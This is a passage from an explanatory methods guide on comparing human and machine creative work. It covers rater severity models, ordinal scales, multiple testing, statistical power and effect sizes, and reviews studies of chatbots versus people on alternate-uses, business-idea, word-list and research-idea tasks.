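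When raters score the same mix of machine and human works, subtracting each rater's mean from their scores does not change the gap between the two averages. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation does change it, because this gives more weight to raters who use a narrow range. The extra weight is useful if those raters see real but small differences, but harmful if their scores are mostly noise.

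A many-facet Rasch model estimates severity and quality together, so it can take into account which works each rater scored. Its basic equation is about neighbouring points on the scale:

log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a given scale or task. Each point on the scale has its own threshold, so the steps between points need not be equal.

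*Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity* (Primi, Silvia and colleagues, 2019) applied such a model to ideas from 298 people, which four raters had scored from 0 to 3. The raters' severities ran from −0.41 (most lenient) to 0.49 (harshest). If an average rater is equally likely to give an idea a 1 or a 2, the log-odds of a 2 are zero. For the harshest rater, the log-odds are −0.49, so the odds are 0.61 and the chance of a 2 is 38%. For the most lenient rater, the chance is 60%.

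These differences hardly affected the results when every rater had scored everything, since people's raw and adjusted averages correlated at 0.99. The researchers then kept only half of the ratings, so that different pairs of raters scored different people. Raw averages from this half correlated at 0.79 with the adjusted averages from the full data, and adjusting them raised the correlation to 0.95. In a smaller data set on metaphors, with 43% of the ratings kept, the correlation was 0.74 with or without the adjustment.

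No model can adjust for differences in raters' severity unless some raters score works that the others also scored. If two raters score only machine works and two others score only human works, and the human works get higher scores, those works may be better or their raters may be more lenient. The data fit both explanations equally well.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a Rasch model to ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, including people. They used separate thresholds for each rater to allow for raters who stay near the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, but after the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

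The new ranking does not show that severity had distorted the old one. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they read, so differences in severity had largely cancelled out in the old ranking. The researchers also had to fit the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a joint model. Separate fits need not share a zero point, which may explain some of the changes in rank. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

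According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), common versions of the Rasch model assume that a rater is equally severe towards everyone they rate and stays equally severe throughout the session. In a comparison of human and machine works, the first assumption means that no rater is harsher on one source than the other. Researchers who use a Rasch model for this comparison should therefore add a term for each rater's difference in severity between the two sources.

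### Ordered scores as plain numbers

Standard mixed models assume equal steps between scores, as averages do. Ordinal regression instead assumes that a rater's opinion lies on a continuous scale and that the score goes up by one each time the opinion passes a cutpoint. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced.

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain how to work out the cutpoints from the scores. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the scores are 1s, the first cutpoint is −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that value. If another 15% are 2s, the second cutpoint is −0.67, which has 25% of the curve below it. The model estimates the cutpoints and the difference between sources together, and can include random effects for raters and works.

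Plain averages can put two sources in the wrong order even when the steps are equal. Suppose raters give these scores to 100 stories by people and 100 by a model:

| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 50 | 3.96 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 35 | 4.30 |

The model's stories score a third of a point higher on average. But raters would give these scores if the underlying quality of the people's stories had a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that of the model's stories had a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. In that case, the people's stories are better on average but score lower, because the scale caps their best stories at 5 while their worst still get low scores.

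An ordinal model can put the two sources in the right order, but only if the researcher lets their spreads differ. The standard version assumes equal spreads, which is often wrong for human and machine works. Half of the human stories got the same top score, so even the more flexible version has to estimate how good the best stories are from the shape of the rest of the curve. That estimate may be wrong if opinions don't follow a bell curve. A scale with more points at the top would provide better evidence than any model.

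Such reversals also happen with real data. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) describes ratings of two films for which a plain-number analysis and an ordinal one showed strong differences in opposite directions. The ordinal model fitted the ratings much better. Liddell and Kruschke warn that the plain-number analysis alone offers no sure way to detect the problem.

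Most researchers nevertheless treat ordered scores as plain numbers. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers on human-computer interaction from 2024 and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordered scores relied on the distances between points on the scale. These included 154 tests of types that many researchers consider safe because they do not assume a bell curve.

### When the simple average is enough

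Averaging the raters' scores for each work and comparing the two sets of averages with an ordinary t-test is usually good enough if every rater has scored every work, few scores are at the ends of the scale, and the sources have similar spreads. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.24, close to the full value of 0.26.

The t-test does not account for individual raters' preferences for one source, so it is worth calculating the gap between sources separately for each rater. If all eight raters score the same source higher, the overall gap cannot be due to only one or two raters' preferences. If five favour one source and three the other, readers should be told about the disagreement, because the average hides it.

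### Several scales at once

Each additional scale raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If two sources are equal and a researcher tests them at the 5% level on five independent scales, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 14 scales it is 51%. Scores on different scales usually rise and fall together, so the true figures are somewhat lower. Extra sources add tests even faster. The chess-puzzle study had four sources and five qualities, which allow 30 comparisons, since four sources form six pairs.

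Syiem and Velloso's own example has this problem. They reanalysed ratings of how demanding people found different kinds of virtual-reality training. The original study had found no significant differences in workload, while their ordinal models found two, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.037. But they had compared three kinds of training with a fourth on nine scales, making 27 tests in all. With that many tests, one or two p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

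The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method protects equally well against false alarms and misses fewer real differences. Suppose five scales give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. Bonferroni requires a value below 0.01, so only the first is significant. Holm's method compares the smallest value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. The first two pass because 0.004 is below 0.01 and 0.012 is below 0.0125. The third fails because 0.03 is above 0.0167.

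Choosing one main scale before collecting the ratings is better still, because the researcher can then test that scale at the full 0.05 significance level and report the others as exploratory.

### Choosing the number of works and raters

Power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The formula for the standard error then gives the number of works needed:

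works per source = (works variance + error variance / raters) / [(difference / 2.8)² / 2 − leaning variance / raters]

To detect a difference of 0.5 points with eight raters and the variances above, the study needs (0.25 + 0.0375) / (0.0159 − 0.005), or about 27 works per source. One or two more would allow for having to estimate the variances. With ten works per source, power could not exceed about 56%, however many raters took part. Judd and colleagues say that many researchers don't expect such a limit. They cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge.

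Too few raters can be just as limiting. With two raters, the formula's denominator is negative (0.0159 − 0.02), so no number of works would be enough. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found in simulations that studies with three raters and 100 items had too little power unless the difference was large. With the variances in the example, three raters and 100 works per source give a standard error of 0.18, and leaning accounts for nearly 80% of the squared standard error.

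If the budget allows only 160 ratings, the researcher can divide them in several ways:

| Raters | Works per source | Works each rater reads | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 0.24 |

Using four raters seems best here, but each has to read 40 works, and four people provide only a rough estimate of how much raters' leanings vary.

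Raters don't all have to read the same works. If the eight raters form two groups of four, and each group reads its own ten works per source, the standard error is 0.21 instead of 0.26, although nobody reads more. If every rater has a separate set, it falls to 0.15. Differences in severity still cancel out because each rater reads the same number of works from each source. But separate sets for every rater require 80 human works, which may be hard to find, and agreement between raters can't be measured because no two read the same work. Two or three groups are a reasonable compromise.

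Giving both sources the same prompts also reduces the standard error of the difference. If 0.10 of the works' variance of 0.25 comes from some prompts leading to better stories than others, that part cancels out when both sources answer every prompt. With ten works per source, the standard error then falls from 0.26 to 0.22 without any additional works or ratings.

The variances must come from a pilot study or from earlier research on similar works. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces made up 26% of the variance, differences between raters' averages 15%, individual tastes for particular faces 33%, and error the remaining 26%. The shares for stories or puzzles could be quite different. A small pilot will estimate the variances only roughly, so it is prudent to repeat the calculation with a works variance and a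 leaning variance well above the pilot's estimates.

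## Comparing scores when human works range from poor to excellent

A machine can have a higher average score than people without making anything as good as their best work. Suppose experts score ten stories by people and ten by a model out of 10:

| Source | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 5.5 | 2.46 |
| Model | 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6.2 | 0.63 |

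The model leads by 0.7 points, although people wrote the two best stories. It leads because it wrote nothing as weak as the three worst human stories. Without those three, the human average would be 6.9.

In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), people and language models had to find connections between concepts. People averaged lower than every model across the three tasks, mainly because many of their answers were invalid. For example, people found a valid analogy 32.9% of the time, and the models 53.4%. Invalid answers lower the human average even when the person only misread the instructions, and they don't show how original the good human answers were.

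### Five ways to describe the same gap

The difference in means, here 0.7 points, is the easiest summary to understand. But it depends on the scale, so readers cannot compare it with a gap on a five-point scale or tell whether it is large.

A standardised difference divides the gap by a standard deviation. When the sources have different spreads, the result depends heavily on which standard deviation the researcher uses. The model's lead is 0.7 / 2.46 = 0.28 human standard deviations, but 0.7 / 0.63 = 1.11 of the model's. Dividing by the square root of the average of the two variances (1.80) gives 0.39. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so the same gap is small in human standard deviations and large in the model's.

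The human standard deviation is usually the best choice, because dividing by it shows how far the machine is from the human average relative to how much human works differ. It also stays the same if a developer makes the model's output more uniform. But rating errors increase every standard deviation, so the same real gap looks smaller when raters are less consistent.

The probability of superiority is the chance that a random work from one source scores higher than a random work from the other, with ties counted as half. The ten human and ten machine stories form 100 pairs. The machine story scores higher in 45 of them and ties in 19, so the model's probability of superiority is 54.5%, slightly above the 50% that would favor neither source. This measure uses only the order of the scores, so it does not assume equal steps on the scale, but it counts a win over a story that scored 2 the same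 as a win over one that scored 5.

If a paper gives only means and standard deviations, a reader can estimate the probability of superiority by assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves:

probability of superiority = share of a standard bell curve below [difference in means / √(variance of A + variance of B)]

For the ten stories, the formula gives 61% instead of 54.5%, so it is only a rough guide when there are few works or the scores are unevenly distributed.

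A percentile shows where a machine's work ranks among the human works. The model's average of 6.2 is higher than six of the ten human scores, which puts it at the 60th percentile.

Finally, a researcher can count the works above or below a fixed score. People wrote two stories that scored 8 or more and three that scored 3 or less, while the model wrote none in either range. The researcher should choose the thresholds before seeing the scores, since the choice can change which source looks better.

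### The alternate-uses study of 2023

*Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) is a good test of these measures because its title is a claim about the best humans. This early study of chatbots used the alternate uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for a common object.

The 256 participants were native English speakers aged 19 to 40, recruited online and paid £2 each. They had 30 seconds per object to type uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. They were told that creative quality mattered more than quantity.

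The researchers also tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Copy.Ai, a writing tool based on GPT-3, in 11 separate sessions each. In a pilot, the chatbots tended to give long answers and more ideas than people did. To match typical human answers, the researchers asked them for one to six ideas per object, each no more than three words long.

Six briefly trained raters scored every idea from 1 to 5 for creativity, without knowing that some came from chatbots. They gave novelty more weight than usefulness, and gave a 1 to illogical or missing answers. The agreement coefficient for the panel's average was between 0.88 and 0.93, depending on the object. A program also measured semantic distance, which is how far each idea is in meaning from the object.

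The table treats each chatbot session as if it were one participant and averages the results over the four objects.

| Measure | People: mean (SD) | Chatbots: mean (SD) | People: lowest to highest | Chatbots: lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, all ideas | 2.47 (0.47) | 2.91 (0.39) | 1.00 to 3.56 | 2.21 to 3.69 |
| Rating, best idea per object | 3.18 (0.53) | 3.61 (0.45) | 1.00 to 4.25 | 2.71 to 4.63 |
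| Semantic distance, all ideas | 0.91 (0.06) | 0.95 (0.03) | 0.69 to 1.03 | 0.90 to 1.01 |
| Semantic distance, most distant idea per object | 0.98 (0.05) | 1.01 (0.04) | 0.69 to 1.06 | 0.90 to 1.04 |

The chatbots' average rating for all ideas was 0.44 points higher than the people's. This is 0.94 human standard deviations, so about 17% of people exceed the chatbot average. The bell-curve formula gives 0.44 / √(0.47² + 0.39²) = 0.72, so a random chatbot session scores higher than a random person about 76% of the time.

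The average chatbot score is at about the 83rd percentile of people, but the average percentile of the chatbot sessions is only 76. Each session's percentile is the share of people it outscores, so averaging these percentiles gives the probability of superiority. A paper that reports a model's percentile should state whether it is the percentile of the average score or the average of the percentiles.

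Poor human answers account for only part of the gap. In 7% of trials, even a person's best idea for an object was rated below 2, which never happened with a chatbot. Some of those people may have run out of time, because anyone who typed nothing in 30 seconds got a 1. Koivisto and Grassini report that excluding the lowest-scoring people did not eliminate the chatbots' lead.

### Whether the best humans won

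The combined results support the paper's title only on semantic distance, where the highest-scoring person averaged 1.03 and the highest-scoring chatbot session averaged 1.01. The raters gave the top session higher scores than the top person, both for all ideas (3.69 against 3.56) and for best ideas (4.63 against 4.25).

The claim is based on the results for single objects. For each object, Koivisto and Grassini compared the highest score for any person's best idea with the highest for any chatbot's, in both ratings and semantic distance. People had the top score in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were the ratings for the box, where ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 each reached 4.83 against 4.67 for the best person, and the semantic distances for the pencil, where Copy.Ai scored highest. These results can differ from the combined ones because someone may have had an excellent idea for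 the rope but only poor ones for the candle, which would lower their average over the four objects.

But these comparisons set the best of about 256 people against the best of 33 sessions. The highest of 256 random draws from a bell curve is expected to lie about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 33 only about 2.1. Using the average ratings for all ideas, this gives the following expected top scores:

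| Number drawn from each source | Expected top person | Expected top chatbot session |
|---|---|---|
| 256 people, 33 sessions | 3.79 | 3.73 |
| 33 people, 33 sessions | 3.46 | 3.73 |
| 256 people, 256 sessions | 3.79 | 4.00 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the top human score would be expected to be slightly higher than the top machine score with the study's own numbers of attempts, but lower if both sources had the same number. The top person actually scored only 3.56, so the bell curve seems to overstate how good the best people were.

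A simpler calculation doesn't assume a bell curve. If the researchers had tested only 33 of the 256 people, chosen at random, the person with the top score for a given object would have had about a 13% chance (33 / 256) of being included. The best of the 33 might still have beaten the chatbots, but would usually have scored lower than the best of all 256.

A source with a lower average can still have better top works if its spread is wide enough. With equal numbers of works, its expected best overtakes the other source's at this many standard deviations above the mean:

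overtaking point = difference in means / difference in standard deviations

For the average ratings, that is 0.44 / (0.47 − 0.39), or 5.5 standard deviations. A person that far above the human mean would score about 5.06, but the scale ends at 5. The extra spread among people was therefore too small to put the best of them ahead on average ratings. It may have been large enough for single objects, but the study does not report those spreads.

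More sessions might have helped the chatbots less than the formula predicts. In pilot tests, the chatbots repeated some answers from session to session, so Koivisto and Grassini stopped at 11 sessions per chatbot. The study does show that a few of its 256 participants had single ideas as good as nearly anything the chatbots produced in 33 sessions, which is a narrower claim than its title makes.

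### More time for the human participants

Thirty seconds is little time to think of something original and type it. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated the experiment in January 2024 with 100 new participants. Half had the original instructions and 30 seconds per object. The other half had two minutes per object and were told to give as many ideas as possible, with equal weight on quality and quantity.

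The researchers ran 33 sessions with the original three chatbots under the original instructions. They also ran 60 sessions under the new instructions, 15 with each of those chatbots and 15 with Google's Bard.

With the original procedure, the chatbots again scored higher than people, both on the average of all ideas and on each participant's best idea per object. With the new procedure, the chatbots still scored higher on the average of all ideas. People's best ideas improved but the chatbots' did not, and the difference in best ideas was no longer significant.

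Carolus and colleagues compared average scores for each person's best idea for each object, so this finding is about typical people, whereas the earlier title was about the few highest scorers. The researchers changed the time and the instructions together, so the experiment cannot show which helped. A non-significant difference between 50 people and 60 sessions also does not prove that the two are equal.

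Agreement between the raters was low. Three people rated the ideas, two to each idea, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 overall, 0.48 for the human ideas and 0.30 for the chatbots'. The researchers then had two new raters identify nonsensical answers, and changed the scores of 247 of the 6,965 answers to zero, one point below the bottom of the scale. People had given 156 of the 247. Zeroing answers lowers a source's average but rarely affects a participant's best idea, so it may have added to the chatbots' lead on the average.

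The semantic distances, which do not depend on the raters, showed the same pattern as the ratings, making the main result more believable than the raters' agreement alone would suggest. People's best ideas also improved, as one would expect with more time, because more time allows a longer list, which has more chances to include a good idea. In the original study, each additional idea raised the rating of a participant's best idea by about 0.14 points and lowered the average rating by about 0.09. Carolus and colleagues adjusted for the number of ideas, but the conclusion depends on how well that adjustment worked.

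### Business ideas from a crowd and from GPT-4

Responses to the alternate uses task are ideas of a few words that nobody will carry out. In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023) compared longer proposals for businesses that reduce waste by reusing resources. They ran a public contest from January to May 2023, paying $10 for each entry and $1,000 for the best. Of the 310 entries, they kept 125 after removing those that were blank, incomplete or off-topic. They also had GPT-4 write proposals for the same contest, using several prompts.

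The researchers then had 300 American adults rate 54 human and 180 GPT-4 proposals, all randomly selected. The raters had shown an interest in the subject and had either some relevant work experience or a passing score on a short test, so they were better informed than most lay raters but not experts. Each person rated three human and ten GPT-4 proposals, and each proposal received about 17 ratings.

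The human proposals averaged 3.505 for novelty (standard deviation 0.513), and GPT-4's averaged 3.385 (0.373). For value, which combined the financial and environmental ratings, the human proposals averaged 3.346 (0.340) and GPT-4's averaged 3.523 (0.228). A random human proposal therefore has about a 57.5% chance of being more novel than a random GPT-4 proposal, and about a 33% chance of being more valuable.

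The differences are much larger at the extremes. These shares are estimates that assume bell curves with the published means and standard deviations:

| Average rating of a proposal | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty above 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Novelty below 3 | 16% | 15% |
| Value above 4 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Value below 3 | 15% | 1% |

People and GPT-4 had almost the same share of proposals with low novelty, but people had more than three times the share of very novel ones. GPT-4 scored higher on value because it wrote hardly any poor proposals, not because it wrote more excellent ones. Its mean value score was higher (3.523, against 3.346 for people), but the human scores had a larger standard deviation (0.340, against 0.228). Dividing the difference in means by the difference in standard deviations shows that human proposals overtake GPT-4's at about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean,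 which is the expected position of the best of 11 works. With more than about 11 proposals from each source, the best human proposal is therefore expected to score higher on value than GPT-4's best, although the average human proposal scores lower.

The individual ratings show a similar pattern. Boussioux and colleagues found that evaluators were 7.4 percentage points less likely to give the top novelty rating to a GPT-4 proposal than to a human one. For value, the difference in top ratings was small and not significant.

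The human lead in average novelty is less certain than the paper suggests. A simple test on the proposals' average scores gave a p-value of 0.116. The paper's mixed model gave a p-value below 0.001, but it had no random effect for individual proposals, so its result applies to these 54 human proposals and not necessarily to others.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 for proposals one after another, instructing it to make each different from the last. These proposals averaged 3.470 for novelty, statistically indistinguishable from the human average. But evaluators were still 5.9 percentage points less likely to give them the top novelty rating than to give it to human proposals. Someone who compared only the averages would have concluded that the instruction had closed the gap.

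The study removed blank and off-topic entries, which raised the human average but probably excluded no outstanding ideas. Evaluators also earned an extra dollar whenever their rating of a proposal's overall quality matched the most common rating. This rewarded them for guessing what others would say and may have discouraged very high or low quality ratings for unusual proposals.

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024), the final version, calls the GPT-4 proposals "human-AI solutions" because people designed the prompts. It reports that they scored higher than the crowd's proposals for overall quality as well as value, but that the crowd's remained more novel, both on average and among the most novel proposals. A company choosing between the two would still have to decide whether it wanted a dependable proposal or a very unusual one.

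### Where newer models rank among people

Larger comparisons since then have mostly used a test with no raters. In the divergent association task, a person or a model lists ten words that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program scores the average semantic distance between them. Automatic scoring makes it practical to test tens of thousands of people. But the ten words need not express an idea, so the results are at best indirect evidence about stories or inventions.

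One of these studies has enough machine results to remove the main doubt about the 2023 comparison. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) covers about 10,000 people and 200,000 word lists from language models. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), people and models both averaged about 79 out of 100, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and the models' only from 70 to 85. The models had 20 times as many attempts and still did not reach the highest human scores, so the number of attempts cannot explain the human lead at the top.

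Models' scores differ a great deal from one another, which casts doubt on Shen's suggestion that models should score the same as people on average because they learn from human data. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave the same test 100 times to each of 14 models and compared their lists with those of 8,907 people. Llama 3.3 had an average percentile of 82, GPT-4.5 of 75, GPT-4o of 43 and a small DeepSeek model of 23. Llama was also very consistent, with none of its 100 lists below the human median.

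Haase and colleagues also gave the models the alternate uses task, and a program scored the answers for originality. They compared these scores with those of 151 people from Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, which had found GPT-4 more original than people on average. All 14 models scored above the average person, with average percentiles from 66 to 78. But only 3 of the models' 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top 10% of human scores. Haase and colleagues conclude that people are about 36 times more likely than the models to produce a standout idea.

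That conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers asked each model for lists of 100 uses and tested 16 objects, which should have produced many thousands of uses, so the 1,061 scores appear to be averages for whole lists. A list could include several outstanding uses and still have an average well short of the top 10%. The result shows that the models rarely produced a list with an outstanding average, but they may have produced individual outstanding uses more often.

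*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people on the word-list test. Several models beat the human average, but none matched the average of the top half, quarter or tenth of people. The researchers describe this as a persistent gap at the highest levels of creativity.

A model could score higher than 78% of people and still fall short of the average for the top half. On a bell curve, that average lies 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean, at the 79th percentile. In one of the experiments, GPT-4's average was higher than 72% of human scores, so it beat many people in the top half.

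Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues selected the highest-scoring people but averaged all 500 lists from each model. If they had randomly divided the 100,000 people into two equal groups and compared one group's average with that of the top half of the other, the first group would also have scored lower. A fairer test would compare the top tenth of human lists with the top tenth of a model's lists, or count how many of each exceed a fixed score.

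### Picking the best of many machine works

Someone who generates 50 stories and keeps the best one cares more about a model's upper range than its average. A wide spread in quality then helps, because they discard the bad stories. With perfect selection, the best of 50 GPT-4 business proposals would be expected to score about 4.22 for novelty (3.385 + 2.25 × 0.373), and the best of 50 human proposals about 4.66. Selection would add 0.84 points to GPT-4's average and 1.15 to the human average, because the human proposals vary more.

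In theory, a model can make up for this by producing more proposals. The best of the study's 54 human proposals would be expected to score about 4.67 for novelty. GPT-4 would need about 2,000 proposals for its best one to do as well, which would cost about $74 at $0.037 each.

Finding that proposal would cost far more. Boussioux and colleagues paid evaluators an average of about $18.40 for 13 ratings, or roughly $24 for the 17 ratings each proposal received. Having people rate 2,000 proposals as thoroughly would cost almost $50,000. An automatic filter could reduce the cost, but only to the extent that it agrees with the raters.

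The calculation also assumes that outputs are independent, but models repeat themselves. On the word-list test, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. If 50 outputs contain only ten different ideas, the expected best is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, not 2.25. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, reduced GPT-4's repetition and raised its scores on this test. It might also produce more failed stories, but these matter less to someone who keeps only the best.

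The top score in a large set is also partly luck. A work can come first because it is excellent or because its raters happened to be generous, and the more works there are, the more chances luck has. If scores follow bell curves, the best estimate of a work's real quality is:

estimated quality = source average + reliability × (score − source average)

In the replication by Carolus and colleagues, alpha was 0.41, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.58 for the average of two raters. An idea that scored 2 points above its source's average would therefore, on average, be only about 1.2 points better than that average. Researchers can avoid this overestimate by having one panel pick the best works and a second panel score them.

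### Matching the summary to the purpose

A company that wants to know whether a model could do a typical employee's work should look at ordinary performance. The difference in means is suitable if every work gets used, as with hundreds of product descriptions, because a very good one can make up for a poor one. The probability of superiority instead measures how often the model's work would be better than an employee's on the same kind of task.

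A film producer looking for one outstanding idea needs to know the share of ideas that score above a high threshold, or the expected score of the best idea among as many as there is time to read. The average score is of little use for this. Humans and machines should get the same number of attempts, unless one is cheap enough to supply more. In that case, the producer can compare what the same budget buys from each, including the cost of reading.

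If nobody will check the works before people see them, the bad ones matter most. A publisher of automatically written bedtime stories should look at the share of a source's stories that fall below an acceptable standard, or at the score that 95% of the source's stories exceed. By the estimates above, about 1% of GPT-4's business proposals score below 3 for value, compared with 15% of the crowd's, so GPT-4 would be the safer source of proposals.

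These shares cover one quality at a time, but a good business idea has to be both novel and valuable. If 17% of human proposals score above 4 for novelty and 2.7% score above 4 for value, the share that do both could be anywhere from zero to 2.7%. To find the actual share, researchers need each proposal's scores, not just the averages, so they can count the proposals that pass both thresholds. A chart of every work's scores, or a data file, lets readers make this count themselves and choose the summary that fits their purpose.

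## Whether ratings predict how an idea turns out

People often choose ideas by their ratings, for instance when a funder supports the proposals that experts score highest. This only makes sense if highly rated ideas tend to turn out well. That is hard to test for novels, because the outcome might be sales or prizes years later, which depend on many things besides quality. Research proposals are easier to study, because someone can carry them out within months and experts can then score the results. But studies of proposals do not show whether ratings of stories predict sales or a writer's later success.

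### Reliable ratings and valid ratings

Reliable ratings are consistent, while valid ratings measure what they are supposed to. A panel's ratings can be reliable without being valid. For example, if every reviewer mistakes technical vocabulary for originality, their originality ratings will agree closely but will measure vocabulary instead.

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experienced researchers compared pairs of research proposals and predicted which proposal in each pair would have more citation impact. They agreed on 12 of the 15 pairs that both judged (kappa = 0.625). This agreement is good, but it does not show that either expert's forecasts were right.

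Discussion can raise agreement in the same way. For *LitPivot* (2026), two experts scored how well research ideas were grounded in earlier literature. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.389 to 0.804 after three rounds of discussion and guideline changes, which took about 140 minutes. The experts had come to apply the same standard, but only evidence from outside the panel could show that it was a better one. They did not try to rate feasibility or impact, because judging those requires carrying out the idea.

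### The 2024 ratings of research ideas

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared research ideas from experts with ideas from a language model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each recruit had ten days to propose a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as mathematics or social bias. Each earned $300, and the writers of the five best proposals earned another $1,000.

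For every human proposal, a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. For a third set of proposals, Si, rather than the program, chose among the machine's ideas. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

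For novelty, the human ideas averaged 4.86, the machine's ideas 5.62, and the machine ideas that Si picked 5.78. Both machine sets scored significantly higher than the human ideas whether the unit of analysis was the review, the idea or the reviewer. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower than the human ideas for feasibility (6.30 against 6.53), but the difference was not significant.

The human ideas were not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The machine's ideas were the highest-ranked of about 200 per topic.

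There were already signs that these scores might be poor predictions. The researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked how well one group's top and bottom quarters matched the other group's scores. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, 66.0% for papers at one large AI conference and 71.9% at another. Reviewers' overall scores also correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty but only 0.10 with feasibility, so their general opinion of an idea had almost nothing to do with whether they thought anyone could carry it out.

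### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ratings predicted how the ideas turned out. They recruited 43 other researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas and the machine had written 24. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and they worked for 103 hours on average. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

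The table gives the average scores before and after execution. The effectiveness score was a prediction before execution and a judgment of the results afterwards. Because of rounding, some changes differ slightly from the differences between the scores shown.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas: before | After | Change | Machine ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
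| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.12 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores fell significantly more for the machine ideas than for the human ideas on all four scales, with adjusted p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. The test treated each idea as one unit and compared it with its own earlier score, which removed much of the variation between ideas.

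It is less clear whether the human ideas ended up better. When Si and colleagues treated the 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality (p = 0.01 for each), but not for novelty (p = 0.21). When they averaged the reviews of each idea, which left 43 data points, no difference was significant, and the p-values on the four scales in the table ranged from 0.18 to 0.59. The first analysis tested only whether human ideas scored higher, while the second tested for a difference in either direction. Halving the second set of p-values to allow for this would still leave the smallest at about 0.09.

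The second analysis is the right one for a claim about human and machine ideas in general, because four reviews of one project all concern the same idea. The study therefore shows that the machine's ideas lost their early lead after execution, but not that the human ideas were better or that the two sources were equal.

Part of the fall in the machine ideas' scores was probably due to chance. The 24 machine ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the machine ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas they carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. The machine ideas therefore led by 1.17 points in this smaller set, instead of 0.4 or 0.5. If the extra lead came from lucky or unlucky first reviews, it would have disappeared in any second round of scoring, even without experiments. But the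 machine ideas lost 1.83 points more than the human ones, so this kind of luck leaves about a point unexplained. It explains even less of the fall in novelty scores, because the machine ideas' novelty lead in the smaller set was close to their lead in the full study.

### Why the machine ideas lost more

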